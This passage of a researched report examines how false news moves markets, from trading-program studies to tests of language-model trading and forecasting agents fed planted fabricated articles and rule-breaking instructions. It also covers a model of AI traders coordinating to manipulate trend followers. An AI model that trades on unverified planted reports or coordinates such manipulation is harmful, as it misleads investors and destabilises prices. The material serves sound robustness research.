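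Bank runs are harder to control because the customers who withdraw their money bear little of the harm. For a single customer, moving money because of a false rumour is an easy precaution, much like stopping a train. But when thousands of customers do it, the bank may have to sell its investments at a loss, and returning the deposits a week later does not undo those sales. A central bank can prevent the sales by lending cash to a sound bank and taking its investments as security. The bank can then pay its customers and repay the loan once the deposits return.

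## Measuring how much news-reading algorithms amplify a false report

An investigator can ask a railway controller or a bank customer why they acted on a false report, but exchange records do not show why a trading program placed an order. Measuring how much trading programs amplified a false report therefore requires an indirect method.

The main difficulty is that prices react to news whether or not software reads it. Suppose news analytics software scores a report of a failed drug trial as highly relevant and very negative, and the drug maker's shares fall 2 percent in the two minutes after the report. The report caused both the score and at least part of the fall. To find the software's own effect, an investigator would need to know how far the shares would have fallen if the software had missed the report. Von Beschwitz and colleagues point out that the ideal experiment would withhold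 the scores for a random set of articles each day. A vendor has little reason to do that to paying clients, but RavenPack's mistakes had a similar effect.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

RavenPack launched its fast scoring service in April 2009 and released improved versions in June 2011 and September 2012. The newer versions were better at identifying the companies in an article and judging how relevant it was to them. RavenPack also ran each version on old articles going back to February 2004. For each article, Von Beschwitz and colleagues therefore had both the score clients received at the time and the score from the 2012 version, which they treated as correct. They counted an article as relevant if its relevance score was 90 or more, as RavenPack advises.

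| | Clients saw it scored as relevant | Clients saw it scored as irrelevant, or not linked to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant according to the 2012 version | Hit | Miss |
| Irrelevant according to the 2012 version | False alarm | Correctly ignored |

False alarms are the closest thing in the data to a false report. In the first seconds after a false alarm, prices moved about as much as after a hit. They began to reverse after about 30 seconds, and by two minutes most of the move had been undone. Von Beschwitz and colleagues concluded that programs traded on the score and that people corrected the price once they had read the article.

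One study compared price reactions to false alarms before and after RavenPack launched its sentiment scores in April 2009. RavenPack scored the earlier false alarms retrospectively, so no trader saw those scores at the time. After the launch, prices moved 0.56 basis points (hundredths of a percent) further in the direction of the score during the first five seconds, which is less than a third of a cent on a $50 share. By comparison, the S&P 500 fell by 93 basis points after the Associated Press hoax of 2013.

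The evidence for the correction is weaker than for the initial overreaction. The estimated correction of 0.66 basis points over the rest of the two minutes is about the right size, but it is not statistically significant and could be due to chance. It is also only a change relative to the years before the launch. In the regression, prices after the first five seconds drifted 1.54 basis points in the direction of the sentiment score before the launch, and still drifted 0.88 basis points in that direction afterward. The 30-second figure comes from a chart of average prices, not a formal test.

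The comparison between hits and misses has much more data behind it, with about 315,000 hits and 7,300 misses between April 2009 and September 2012. For each article, von Beschwitz and colleagues measured how much of the price reaction came early:

early share = |*r*₁| / (|*r*₁| + |*r*₂|)

Here *r*₁ is the return from one second before the article to five seconds after it, and *r*₂ is the return over the rest of the two minutes. If a stock rises by 0.1 percent in the first period and 0.9 percent in the second, the early share is 10 percent. Five seconds is long enough for a program to trade but too short for a person to read an article and act on it.

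The early share averaged 13.2 percent. It was 1.3 percentage points higher for hits than for misses, or 10 percent of the average. Trading volume also came sooner after hits, with an early share 0.5 percentage points higher, or 9 percent of its average. Liquidity fell in the same five seconds. Compared with misses, trades after hits took place further from the mid price, and each dollar traded moved the price more. This is consistent with market makers protecting themselves from traders who read the news faster.

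### The placebo test

Von Beschwitz and colleagues tested whether traders would have reacted faster to hits than to misses even without the software, because hits were clearer or more important articles. They repeated the comparison for February 2004 to March 2009, before clients had the scores. If the articles themselves explained the difference, it should have appeared then too. They found no significant difference in the speed of the price reaction, the speed of trading or the change in liquidity.

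Hits and misses were also about equally important before the launch. Over two minutes, hits moved prices 3.2 basis points more than correctly ignored articles did, and misses moved them 3.1 basis points more. False alarms moved prices 2.5 basis points more than correctly ignored articles did, so they were more newsworthy, and comparing those two groups would have exaggerated the software's effect.

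A placebo test can also show no effect because it has too little data. Von Beschwitz and colleagues therefore tested directly whether the gap between hits and misses grew after the launch, and found that it did.

A simple comparison of prices before and after the launch would have been misleading, because high-frequency trading was growing in the same years. The share of the two-minute reaction to hits that came in the first ten seconds rose from 28.4 percent before April 2009 to 35.7 percent afterwards, but RavenPack cannot account for all of that increase. The 7.3-point rise looks far larger than the 1.3 points above, although the two measures differ somewhat.

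All these figures come from the working paper of October 2015. The final article, which von Beschwitz and colleagues published in *The Review of Asset Pricing Studies* in 2020, reached the same main conclusions and described the price distortions as small. It added that the software had its greatest effect after press releases. A 2018 version had attributed this to press releases being timelier and easier for software to interpret, but the 2020 article attributes it to the software "seeing through" their positive spin. That ability would not help against a forgery like the Vinci release of 2016, which contained only bad news.

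### From a wrong score to a false report

RavenPack's false alarms were genuine articles with the wrong label, and anyone who read one could see within thirty seconds that it hardly concerned the company. A person reading the forged Vinci release would have found it relevant and very negative, just as the software rated it. Correcting a fabrication requires outside evidence, such as a call to the company's spokesman, and Vinci's shares went on falling for minutes. Thirty seconds is therefore too low an estimate of how long a fabricated report can distort a price.

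The study may also understate the total effect of automatic reading, because it covers only one vendor. Other companies sell similar scores, and some trading firms write their own software. However, the data end in 2012, and software might now correct a wrong score before any person does, because a modern language model can read a whole article in seconds.

Traders relied more on the scores in industries where the scores had recently predicted prices well. If the scores' predictions in an industry over the previous six months had been one standard deviation better than average, their effect on prices in the first five seconds was 57 to 100 percent larger. This makes sense for genuine news, but it also means that a false report has a larger effect on prices if it enters a trusted feed.

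### Why trade on a report before checking it?

A trader who knows that some reports are false may still profit from acting on every report immediately. Dugast and Foucault (2017) modeled this choice in *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* and gave the Associated Press hoax as an example of a misleading early signal.

In the model, a share is eventually worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its price starts at 0.5. An early signal then points to one of the two values. With probability θ the signal is genuine and reveals the true value; otherwise it is noise. Fast speculators trade on it immediately, while checkers wait one period to learn whether it was genuine. Ordinary investors also buy and sell, for reasons unrelated to the signal. The market maker sees only the balance of all orders and sets the price equal to the share's expected value given that balance.

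Let α₁ be the number of fast speculators and α₂ the number of checkers, both as a fraction of the number of ordinary investors. With probability α₁, the fast speculators' orders are heavy enough to reveal what the signal was. The price then jumps to (1 + θ)/2 after a good signal or drops to (1 − θ)/2 after a bad one. If the signal was noise, checkers trade in the opposite direction, and with probability α₂ they bring the price back to 0.5. The chance that a signal causes a price move that later reverses is therefore

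α₁ × α₂ × (1 − θ).

If 90 percent of signals are genuine, α₁ is 0.4 and α₂ is 0.6, then 2.4 percent of signals cause a reversal. Doubling the number of fast speculators doubles that share to 4.8 percent.

Despite occasional losses on false signals, a fast speculator in this example still earns an average of θ(1 − α₁)/2 = 0.27 per share, before paying for the signal. A firm that checked every report first would avoid those losses but would often trade after the price had moved.

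A more reliable source causes fewer false price moves, but each one is larger. The price jumps by θ/2, where θ is the share of signals that are genuine, so a false signal moves the price by 0.45 when 90 percent of signals are genuine and by 0.25 when half are.

In an earlier version of the model, Dugast and Foucault (2014) concluded in *False News, Informational Efficiency, and Price Reversals* that cheaper technology for fast trading would cause more sudden reversals, even as it made prices more informative. In the 2017 version, the number of speculators who pay to check signals can also change. A checker gains little from learning that a signal was genuine once fast speculators have moved the price. Cheaper early signals therefore lead fewer speculators to pay for checking, unless most signals are noise.

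Counting reversals can therefore miss part of the harm. If the number of fast speculators in the example above doubles and the number of checkers halves, reversals stay at 2.4 percent of signals, but the share of signals that leave an uncorrected error in the price rises from 1.6 to 5.6 percent. Dugast and Foucault (2018) concluded more generally, in *Data abundance and asset price informativeness*, that cheap early signals can make prices less informative in the end because they reduce demand for careful analysis.

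This hardly matters for a hoax such as the Associated Press tweet, since everyone can learn for free from a public denial that the report is false. It matters more for claims like those about Farmland Partners, which only a costly study of the company's finances could settle.

### Three amplifiers

In Dugast and Foucault's model, the market maker never stops quoting and nobody trades just because the price has moved, so the price moves only as far as the signal justifies. It can move further in a real market, because automatic reading produces a burst of early orders, withdrawn quotes make each order move the price more, and trend-following programs respond to the price move with more orders.

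A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how these amplifiers combine. Suppose that programs and people who believe a false report sell *Q* million shares, and that each million shares sold lowers the price by λ percent. For every 1 percent that the price falls, trend followers sell another *g* million shares. The total fall *F*, in percent, is then

*F* = λ(*Q* + *gF*), and so *F* = λ*Q* / (1 − λ*g*).

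With *Q* = 4, λ = 0.1 and *g* = 5, the price falls by 0.8 percent. If market makers withdraw some of their bids and λ rises to 0.15, the price falls by 2.4 percent, three times as far, although λ has risen by only 50 percent. If λ*g* reaches 1, each round of selling sets off another at least as large, and the price keeps falling until something else stops it.

The 2.4 percent fall would have been 0.6 percent without trend followers, or 0.8 percent if all the original bids had stayed in place. Trend following therefore seems to account for three-quarters of the fall and withdrawn quotes for two-thirds, which adds up to more than 100 percent. A claim that machines caused a certain percentage of a fall means little without a description of what would have happened otherwise.

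#### Automatic reading

Trading programs certainly could have read the Associated Press tweet in 2013. According to Gandel, Streambase, which supplied technology to fast trading firms, had let its clients feed tweets into their programs since 2009. How many firms did so is less clear. Chris Malloy, a Harvard professor, had estimated a year before the tweet that nearly a third of high-frequency firms were considering whether to use sources such as news articles, but that figure doesn't show how many traded on them.

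Tero Karppi of the University at Buffalo and Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research studied the crash as an example of algorithms working as designed. R&D World's article about their research, *With One False Tweet, Computer-based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (2015), called the crash a computer-based event because it was so fast, but acknowledged that nobody knew the exact cause. Speed alone is weak evidence of that, because the fall took more than two minutes, and a person can read one sentence and sell within seconds.

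Hunsader, the market researcher who timed the first high-frequency trades at 15 seconds after the tweet, thought instead that people had made the first trades. Most programs respond within milliseconds, and most of those that trade on news wait for specific events, such as the monthly jobs figures. This is the better argument, although a program that waited for other accounts to repeat the tweet could also have started late. Users retweeted it 4,000 times in less than five minutes.

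In April 2025, prices began to climb before the first visible posts about a tariff pause and peaked before the Reuters headline, so programs reading the posts or the headline could not have started the rise. Programs may have bought in response to the posts between 10:11 and 10:18, but the published timelines contain no order records that would show whether they did.

#### Withdrawal of quotes

The evidence for 2013 is strongest on this point. Hunsader told Gandel that 20 percent of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds, a faster withdrawal than in the flash crash of 2010. The Toronto records that Baldauf and Mollner studied are consistent with this, since fast brokers' waiting orders filled fewer trades in the first half-minute and the spread later widened.

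Neither finding shows how much further the price fell as a result. An exchange could estimate this by replaying the sell orders against the bids in the book just before the tweet. The estimate would be rough, because some sellers would have behaved differently if the price had fallen less.

The published timelines for April 2025 give the times of posts and the level of the S&P 500, but not bids and offers, so they can't show whether market makers withdrew their quotes. Market makers may have done so, because the index had opened 4.7 percent down that morning and they had good reason to be cautious, but confirming it would require quote data.

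#### Programs that follow trends

Hunsader believed that trend-following programs joined the selling in 2013 after it had started. He suggested that the bad news may already have made some of them ready to sell, so they left the market faster than usual. He described them to Gandel as "just a bunch of machines that act like lemmings." This is an expert's interpretation of the pattern of trades, and orders from a person selling because the price was falling could look much the same.

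The best evidence of trend following in April 2025 is about how people behaved. The Walter Bloomberg account and CNBC both picked up the headline partly because prices were already rising. Trading programs may also have been buying, but rising prices and headlines could have reinforced each other without them.

### The case for blaming people

Nir Vulkan, an Oxford economist, doubted that fast programs were the main cause of the market fall after the fake Pentagon image of 2023. He argued that most automated money is invested for longer periods. The programs that hedge funds favour may hold a position for weeks, Pladson reported, so a fall that reverses by the end of the day does not affect them. A person who sees an alarming headline beside a falling price may find it much harder not to trade.

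The RavenPack study gives this view some support, since wrong scores moved prices by only about half a basis point on average. But that average covers routine company news, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a report that the president has been injured, which could lead many more programs to sell at once.

Ignoring a sudden fall is also not enough to steady a price. A program that ignores the fall does not add to the selling, but it does not buy either. Prices during those minutes depend on whoever is trading, however much money the funds that are not trading hold. Some slow programs will even sell at the false price, because they are working through a large order on a fixed schedule. Mutual funds do much of their trading this way, and Hunsader named them in 2013 as likely losers.

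A stronger argument is that in April 2025 people wrote and repeated the posts and put the headline on television. The rise also took ten minutes, which left plenty of time for people to buy.

These steps explain how the claim spread, but not who bought shares. People could have done nearly all the publishing while programs did nearly all the trading. For April 2025, it is fair to conclude that human misjudgment was essential to the spread of the headline, and that how much of the buying machines did is unknown. The most likely account of 2013 is that people sold first, market makers' programs then withdrew quotes, and trend-following programs added to the selling. There is good evidence only for the withdrawal of quotes.

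### Models of AI traders and trend followers

Recent theoretical work examines what might happen as trend followers or AI traders become more common. *Fake News and Asset Price Dynamics* (Mignot, Pellizzari and Westerhoff, 2024) models a market in which traders choose between two rules. Chartists expect the current price trend to continue, and fundamentalists expect the price to return to the value that the company's dividends justify. Traders tend to switch to whichever rule has recently done better after costs. In the model, fake news makes dividends harder to judge, which raises the cost of being a fundamentalist.

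When the price is at rest, the share of chartists is

*N* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*C*)),

where *C* is the cost of researching fundamentals and β measures how readily traders switch. Small disturbances die out as long as *N* × χ is less than 1 + *r*, where χ is the strength with which chartists extrapolate and *r* is the interest rate. With an interest rate of 1 percent and χ = 1.5, the market is stable until chartists make up 67 percent of traders. If β*C* is 0.5, their share is 62 percent and the market is stable. If fake news doubles the cost, their share rises to 73 percent, and prices start to swing without any further news.

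This result holds even if the fake stories are not mostly good news or mostly bad news, since random falsehoods raise the cost of research just as well. But it concerns a steady flow of fake news over many rounds of trading rather than the few minutes after a single hoax. It also defines chartists by their behaviour, so they could be people or programs.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) considers programs that learn from experience in a market where a formula sets the price, as on some cryptocurrency exchanges. Such programs can learn to amplify trend followers instead of trading against them. The paper also derives a threshold of stress beyond which market making collapses. Market makers then return only after conditions become better than they were when trading broke down. If real markets work this way, a denial could end belief in a false report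 without immediately restoring liquidity. After the 2013 hoax, the spread in Toronto was occasionally wider, which fits this pattern but is a very mild example.

The speculators in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* can also plan ahead. A few well-informed AI traders together push the price away from its true value, let trend followers carry it further, and then coordinate their selling. The plan can fail once the bubble is large, because sticking to it is no longer in each speculator's interest. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes the danger as manipulation of investors who follow trends. No false report is necessary, so an investigator who finds a sudden rise and reversal should not assume that a headline caused it.

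The contrast between people who panic and programs that don't may also weaken as firms adopt language models. In the simulated markets of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders picked up habits from human investors, including expecting recent price moves to continue. But they acted on their expectations much more consistently than ordinary investors, whose trades often have little connection to the beliefs they report. Many people who believe a false headline never trade on it, and language-model traders might be more likely to.

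## Testing trading and forecasting systems built on language models

In a laboratory test, a researcher can give a language-model trading agent the same market data twice, with and without a fabricated news item, and compare the two decisions. Exchange records don't allow this comparison because they can't show what a trading program would have done without the false report.

### How an agent decides

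Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built a simple trading agent from 130 lines of code and a single call to a language model. The program collects recent prices, technical indicators, the account's holdings and available cash, and the latest news, and puts them into one prompt with a trading strategy. The model replies with buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. More elaborate agents divide the work among several model calls that act as analysts, a risk manager and a trader.

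Forecasting systems work similarly but produce a probability or a predicted return instead of an order. Most first search a news archive or the web, a step known as retrieval, and the model then reads only the passages found.

Ordinary investors can already use trading agents. In 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agent accounts by September, according to Wang and Saxena's earlier paper, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026).

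### What a test has to compare

The researcher first runs the agent on real prices and news to get a clean decision, then adds the planted item, changes nothing else and runs it again. In its simplest form, the attack success rate is

runs in which the decision changed / all runs.

The researcher should compare this number with two controls. The first is a repeat of the clean run, which shows how many decisions change by chance, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. The second is a run with a genuine article in the same place, because relevant news ought to change some decisions. An agent that sells after a true report of fraud is working as intended, so the problem with selling after a false report is that the agent acted without checking it.

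### Fabricated news against planted instructions

In October 2026 Wang and Saxena reported about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. They assumed a weak attacker, who could publish text where the agent would pick it up as news but had no access to the agent itself. Fabricated news changed 62 percent of decisions in the main test. Planted instructions, which try to make the model abandon its rules, changed only 14 percent. (Some of those instructions tried to misuse tools that this agent lacked. Without them, the figure is 16 percent.)

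The difference makes sense because a planted instruction conflicts with the agent's task, while false news looks like the information the task requires. A firm that tested its agent only against planted instructions would badly underestimate its exposure to false news.

The ten thousand decisions in the main test are weaker evidence than ten thousand independent decisions would be, because they cover only 15 stocks on a single trading day, with each combination of stock and planted text repeated ten times. Success rates ranged from 34 percent for Microsoft to 87 percent for Amazon, so different stocks or a different day could have produced a very different average. Fabricated news succeeded more often than planted instructions on all 15 stocks, so that ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

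Chance does not explain the result either, since none of 150 repeated clean runs produced a different decision. Fabricated news about the wrong company changed only 7 percent of decisions, which suggests that the agent was responding to the content and not just to the extra text. But the study did not include genuine articles as a control, so a true report of an equally serious event might have changed as many decisions as the fabricated news about the right company did.

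Presentation also mattered. For one fabricated item, small edits that left the claim intact reduced the success rate from 100 percent to zero. That result comes from five repeats on one stock, so it needs confirmation. If it holds more widely, filters based on a report's style could also block genuine breaking news, which shares the same features.

Wang and Saxena ran their main agent on GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, because cost and speed matter to retail traders. They also tried five of the strongest attacks on larger models, using five stocks. The attacks swayed GPT-4o-mini in 65 percent of the combinations of attack and stock, GPT-4o in 44 percent and GPT-5 in 45 percent. Each percentage is based on only 25 combinations. The researchers had also selected attacks that worked well on the cheaper model, so the 45 percent does not estimate how often GPT-5 would act on a typical fake.

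GPT-5 did better in one respect. On the two stocks where it had planned no trade, it never acted on a type of fabricated event that had always changed the cheaper model's decision. On the three stocks where it had planned to buy, the same fabrication still changed its decision in at least a third of runs.

A test can also make a model look safer than it is by labelling planted items as adversarial, as most of these experiments did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision in response to a labelled item, but did so 46 percent of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines.

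### Pooled analysts and debating analysts

Splitting the decision among several model calls can help a lot or not at all, depending on how the calls are connected. Wang and Saxena compared several arrangements on eight stocks, with five planted items and five repeats of each combination.

In the pooled arrangement, three analysts separately assess the company's finances, its price patterns and the mood of the market. Another model call combines their views, and a trader acts on the summary. This arrangement cut the success rate from 75 percent for a single agent to 9 percent. A simpler chain, in which a news analyst reports to a risk reviewer and then a trader, cut it to 28 percent.

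In the debate, three analysts gave their views and discussed them over two rounds before the trader decided. The success rate was 74 percent, almost the same as for a single agent. The analysts tended to agree around the fabricated story during the discussion, so it appeared to have three opinions in its favour, but they had all read the same false item and provided no independent confirmation. The April 2025 tariff headline involved the same kind of circular sourcing, but here it happened inside one program.

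These figures measure changes from the single agent's clean decision. Success measured against each arrangement's own clean decision was 10 percent for pooling and 84 percent for debate, which makes the contrast slightly stronger.

The main concern with pooling is that it might also make the trader ignore true news. The fabricated story still appeared in the analysts' work in every run, but the trader saw a cautious summary of it and usually did not act. Wang and Saxena found that the pooled system traded as often as the single agent when there was no attack. However, each traded only one of the eight stocks, and neither test included a true report of a sudden disaster. A system that ignores nine out of ten alarming reports, whether true or false, is of little use for trading on news. Pooling also requires more model calls, and the price may move while the trader waits for them.

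### Forecasts after one false article

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, November 2026) included the missing control and used newer models, among them GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. It covered 183 questions about stocks and 308 prediction-market questions about politics, sport and economic data. For each question, a separate model wrote one false article supporting a chosen answer, and the researchers added the article to a private archive of real news, so nothing false reached the public.

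In the first test, the model received the article directly, along with four genuine passages. The article reversed 82 percent of the stock forecasts that had contradicted it, and 74 percent of the prediction-market forecasts. Rerunning the model without the article reversed 17 percent of stock forecasts by chance, so the article accounts for most, but not all, of the stock reversals.

A genuine article in the same position had about a third of the effect. It changed 22 percent of stock decisions, compared with 64 percent for the false article, and 17 percent of prediction-market decisions, compared with 52 percent. This control shows that the false claim had an effect beyond that of adding a new document. But the genuine articles were ordinary news, while the false ones argued for a particular answer, so the control doesn't show that models respond more strongly to falsehoods than to equally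 striking true reports.

The models were poor at distinguishing fabricated passages from genuine ones. When Zhang and Stadie showed them one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, four models flagged 98 percent of the fakes but also 46 percent of the genuine passages. A model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff, so real and invented news can be equally unfamiliar to it. The models did much better when told that exactly one of five passages was false, picking the right one 94 percent of the time, but nobody can give a working system that hint.

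Forecasts became less cautious when the models read contradictory false articles. With no false articles, 68 percent of forecasts on one set of stock questions were too close to zero to act on. With two false articles that disagreed with each other, only 31 percent were. Most of the models' written explanations mentioned the conflict, but none expressed uncertainty about the direction of the forecast.

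### Wide searches find more fakes

A false article can affect a forecast only if the system finds it. On 60 stock questions, a system that searched once found it in 17 percent of runs. Zhang and Stadie also tested two designs that search much more widely. The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, uses ten agents that search separately and a supervisor that reviews their forecasts. It found the false article in 88 percent of runs. A system from xAI, which averages eight forecasts by the company's Grok model, found it in 90 percent.

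The table shows how often the article reversed an opposing forecast when each system did its own searching.

| System | Stocks | Politics | Economic data | Sport |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single search | 33% | 31% | 30% | 16% |
| AIA Forecaster | 33% | 63% | 46% | 22% |
| Grok system | 41% | 74% | 57% | 26% |

On stocks, the single search and the AIA Forecaster have the same result for different reasons. Across all the stock questions, the single-search system reversed about 76 percent of opposing forecasts when it found the article and 20 percent when it did not. With the article turning up in 17 percent of runs, the expected total is

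0.17 × 76 + 0.83 × 20 ≈ 30 percent,

close to the 33 percent in the table. More than half of that comes from runs in which the model never saw the article. The AIA Forecaster usually did see it, so most of its 33 percent is a real effect.

When the researchers placed the article in the search results, the AIA supervisor wrote in 29 percent of runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor could overrule the agents' average only when its confidence was high, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. A rule that gave less weight to events with a single source would make use of these warnings.

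Both systems were reconstructed from published descriptions and searched archives of only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages. The live versions search the open web, where an unknown site competes with far more material and may rank too low to be read. The 90 percent figure is good evidence that wide searches are more exposed than single ones, but weak evidence of how often the live systems would find a fake.

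An operator who looked only at average accuracy could easily miss the damage. On the stock questions, average accuracy was 48 percent without the false articles and 52 percent with them, a difference small enough to be chance. But accuracy fell from 50 to 15 percent when an article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46 to 86 percent when it happened to point the right way. The forecasts had largely become copies of the attacker's guess, and the two effects cancelled out because an attacker doesn't know the outcome in advance.

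### Filtering and splitting the evidence

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences. With filtering, the model first classifies each passage separately and discards any it classifies as fabricated. With split retrieval, the system divides the archive into eight parts, makes a forecast from each and reports the median. A single false article can then affect only one of the eight forecasts.

Suppose the eight parts of a system predict returns of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 percent. The mean and median are both 1.1 percent. If a false article changes the last forecast to −3 percent, the mean falls by half, to 0.55 percent, but the median falls only to 1.05 percent. An attacker would have to change the forecasts of about half the parts to make the median negative.

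| Defence | Opposing forecasts reversed, undefended | With the defence | Clean decisions changed by the defence | Clean decisions changed by a simple re-run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Filtering | 74% | 23% | 27% | 18% |
| Split retrieval | 82% | 14% | 21% | 9% |

The result for split retrieval overstates its benefit, because it compares an article that reaches all eight forecasts with one that reaches only one. When the systems ran their own searches on a separate set of questions, reversals fell only from 22 to 14 percent.

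Both defences also suppress real news. The filter removed nearly every fake, but also 34 percent of genuine passages and 47 percent of the fresh genuine articles used as controls. Split retrieval weakened the response to a fresh genuine article by about a third. Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy on clean days, though the test could not have detected a loss of a few percentage points. Missing almost half of the new articles is a serious problem for a system meant to react to news, even if its average accuracy does not fall.

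An attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it with little effort. Publishing several articles raised the reversal rate under split retrieval from 15 to 38 percent. Split retrieval divides the archive by passage rather than by source, so one forger's text can appear in several parts. A subtler kind of falsification reversed 32 percent of opposing forecasts when the filter was in place, the same as with no filter.

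The defences withstood more false articles when used together. With four false articles in the archive, they kept reversals to between 7 and 11 percent, about the 9 percent expected by chance. With sixteen articles of the subtler kind, reversals rose to 18 percent. The combination changed 29 percent of clean decisions, compared with 9 percent for a simple re-run, and discarded 39 percent of genuine passages. It also needed 48 model calls for each forecast instead of one.

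Split retrieval requires control of the archive, so a company that searches the open web cannot use it in this form. It could still filter out or give less weight to claims that only one independent source supports. Wang and Saxena also propose signed sources and limits on position size, neither of which requires the model to recognise a fake, but they did not measure how well either works.

### Why published success rates disagree

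Other studies report much lower figures or use a different measure. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed 26.7 percent of an agent's decisions about Bitcoin. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured investment returns and gave no success rate.

| Study | What counts as success | Did the system have to find the item? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Any change in the action or number of shares | No | 62% |
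| Zhang and Stadie, article placed in front of the model | An opposing forecast changes direction | No | 74–82% |
| Zhang and Stadie, stocks, wide search | An opposing forecast changes direction | Yes | 33–41% |
| Liu and colleagues | Any change in the decision | Yes | 26.7% |
| Yan and colleagues | None, since the study compares returns | No | Monthly return of 5.26% instead of 11.59% |

Definitions account for part of the gap. Zhang and Stadie's main measure excludes forecasts that already agreed with the false article, because the article could not reverse them. On the prediction-market questions, the article reversed 74 percent of opposing forecasts but changed 52 percent of all forecasts.

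The definition of success can also hide an effect completely. Wang and Saxena recorded a success rate of zero for agents that already owned the stock, because those agents had been about to sell anyway. That result does not mean owning a stock protects an agent from false news.

In Zhang and Stadie's stock test, the reversal rate varied by model, from 75 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97 percent for Grok 4.20. Newer models were not consistently safer.

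*AutoRedTrader*'s figure is probably low because its planted items were subtle alterations of real news, not invented events. Zhang and Stadie found that subtle falsifications worked less than half as often as invented events. Failure to find the fakes does not explain the low figure, because 69 percent of the items the agent retrieved were planted. (*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) misreads the 69 percent as the share of fakes that reached the agent.)

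The *AutoRedTrader* test was also very small. It covered 60 days of Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023, so 26.7 percent is 16 changed decisions. The next-best method changed 13, and a three-decision difference is weak evidence that one method is better. Liu and colleagues did not report repeating the run without the attack, so some of the 16 changes may be due to chance. Giving the agent a summary of recent price history reduced the number of changed decisions to 11, which is promising, but some of that reduction may also be due to chance.

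*TradeTrap* replayed one month of trading in about 100 US stocks. An agent that chose its own steps earned 7.81 percent without news, 11.59 percent with genuine news and 5.26 percent with fake news. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps earned 5.83 percent with fake news and spread its money across more stocks. Yan and colleagues concluded that the fixed sequence partly protected it. The wider spread supports this, but the returns do not, because the comparison did not test the fixed-sequence agent with genuine news. In the paper's other experiments, that agent earned only about 1 percent without any attack.

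Returns are a poor measure of whether an attack worked, because trades chosen by an attacker can still make money. In the *AutoRedTrader* test, the agent gained 23.5 percent without an attack and 52.7 percent under one of the weaker attacks. Wang and Saxena simulated a sustained campaign of false good news and found that accounts that started with $10,000 ended with an average of $1,309 more than without it. The false news had led the agent to buy shares that happened to rise.

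### Would similar agents trade together?

The main concern is that thousands of agents could read the same false report and place the same order within seconds, since one agent selling would hardly affect the market. In June 2026, Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding by AI agents. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, calls such risks "mechanistically plausible", which fits the evidence.

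Different models respond to some of the same fakes. Wang and Saxena gave 12 strong planted items to four models from three companies, and each model changed its decision in 46 to 72 percent of trials. These averages do not show how often all four models made the same trade after the same item. Wang and Saxena argue that one post could move many accounts together, but they tested agents one at a time.

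Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured similarity directly. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value explained. If what remains has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between models, then the average across *N* models has variance

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ².

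Only the first term shrinks as more models join. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Even if many such models trade, their average therefore varies about as much as the average of two independent ones.

More capable models responded more similarly, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Using models from several suppliers may therefore protect a market less than hoped. However, the finding rests on 21 overlapping pairs drawn from only seven models. The scenarios also included price trends and analysts' opinions, so some of the similarity may reflect sensible responses to shared information.

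In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that this similarity helped when the agents had good information. The more agents took part, the closer the price stayed to its true value. But when every agent received eight comments per round saying the shares were worth 25 to 30 percent less than the valuation signal indicated, the price error grew to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. This was a harsh test because the false commentary was unanimous and never corrected, whereas most of the hoaxes in earlier sections drew a denial within minutes or hours.

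Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that three recent models sold an entire holding after one fake headline, and also after the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 2000. When 400 agents that behaved this way traded in a simulated market, the headline caused a crash in every run. Adding automatic halts and loss limits outside the model prevented the crash.

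The figure of 400 is a poor guide to a real exchange. Each simulated agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within a single decision cycle. A larger market could absorb more selling, and real agents hold different amounts of different stocks and make decisions at different times. An agent that decides once a day might not see a false report until after it has been corrected.

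Some evidence also suggests that language models do not behave uniformly. Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people did, although another study found that models largely copied whatever analyst rating they were shown, even a fake one. In a further study, leading models gave repeatable answers to identical inputs only 50 to 96 percent of the time. If a model's answers to the same input vary, thousands of accounts using it won't all make the same trade, but enough of them could still trade in the same direction to move a price.

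The possible size of that effect is very uncertain. Wang and Saxena's agent placed orders worth about $16,000 after each fake, out of $20,000 in buying power. If all 150,000 Robinhood agent accounts had the same buying power and reacted the same way, their orders would total $2.4 billion. The real figure would be much lower, because many accounts will have less money, follow other stocks or ignore the report. But even 1 percent of that total, $24 million, could move the price of a thinly traded share.

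Brokers could use records they already hold to test whether trading agents herd. After the next false report, they could compare orders from agent accounts with those from other customers trading the same stock. If the agents' orders were more one-sided and closer together in time, that would be the first direct evidence of herding by agents in a live market.

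## Checking where a report or image came from

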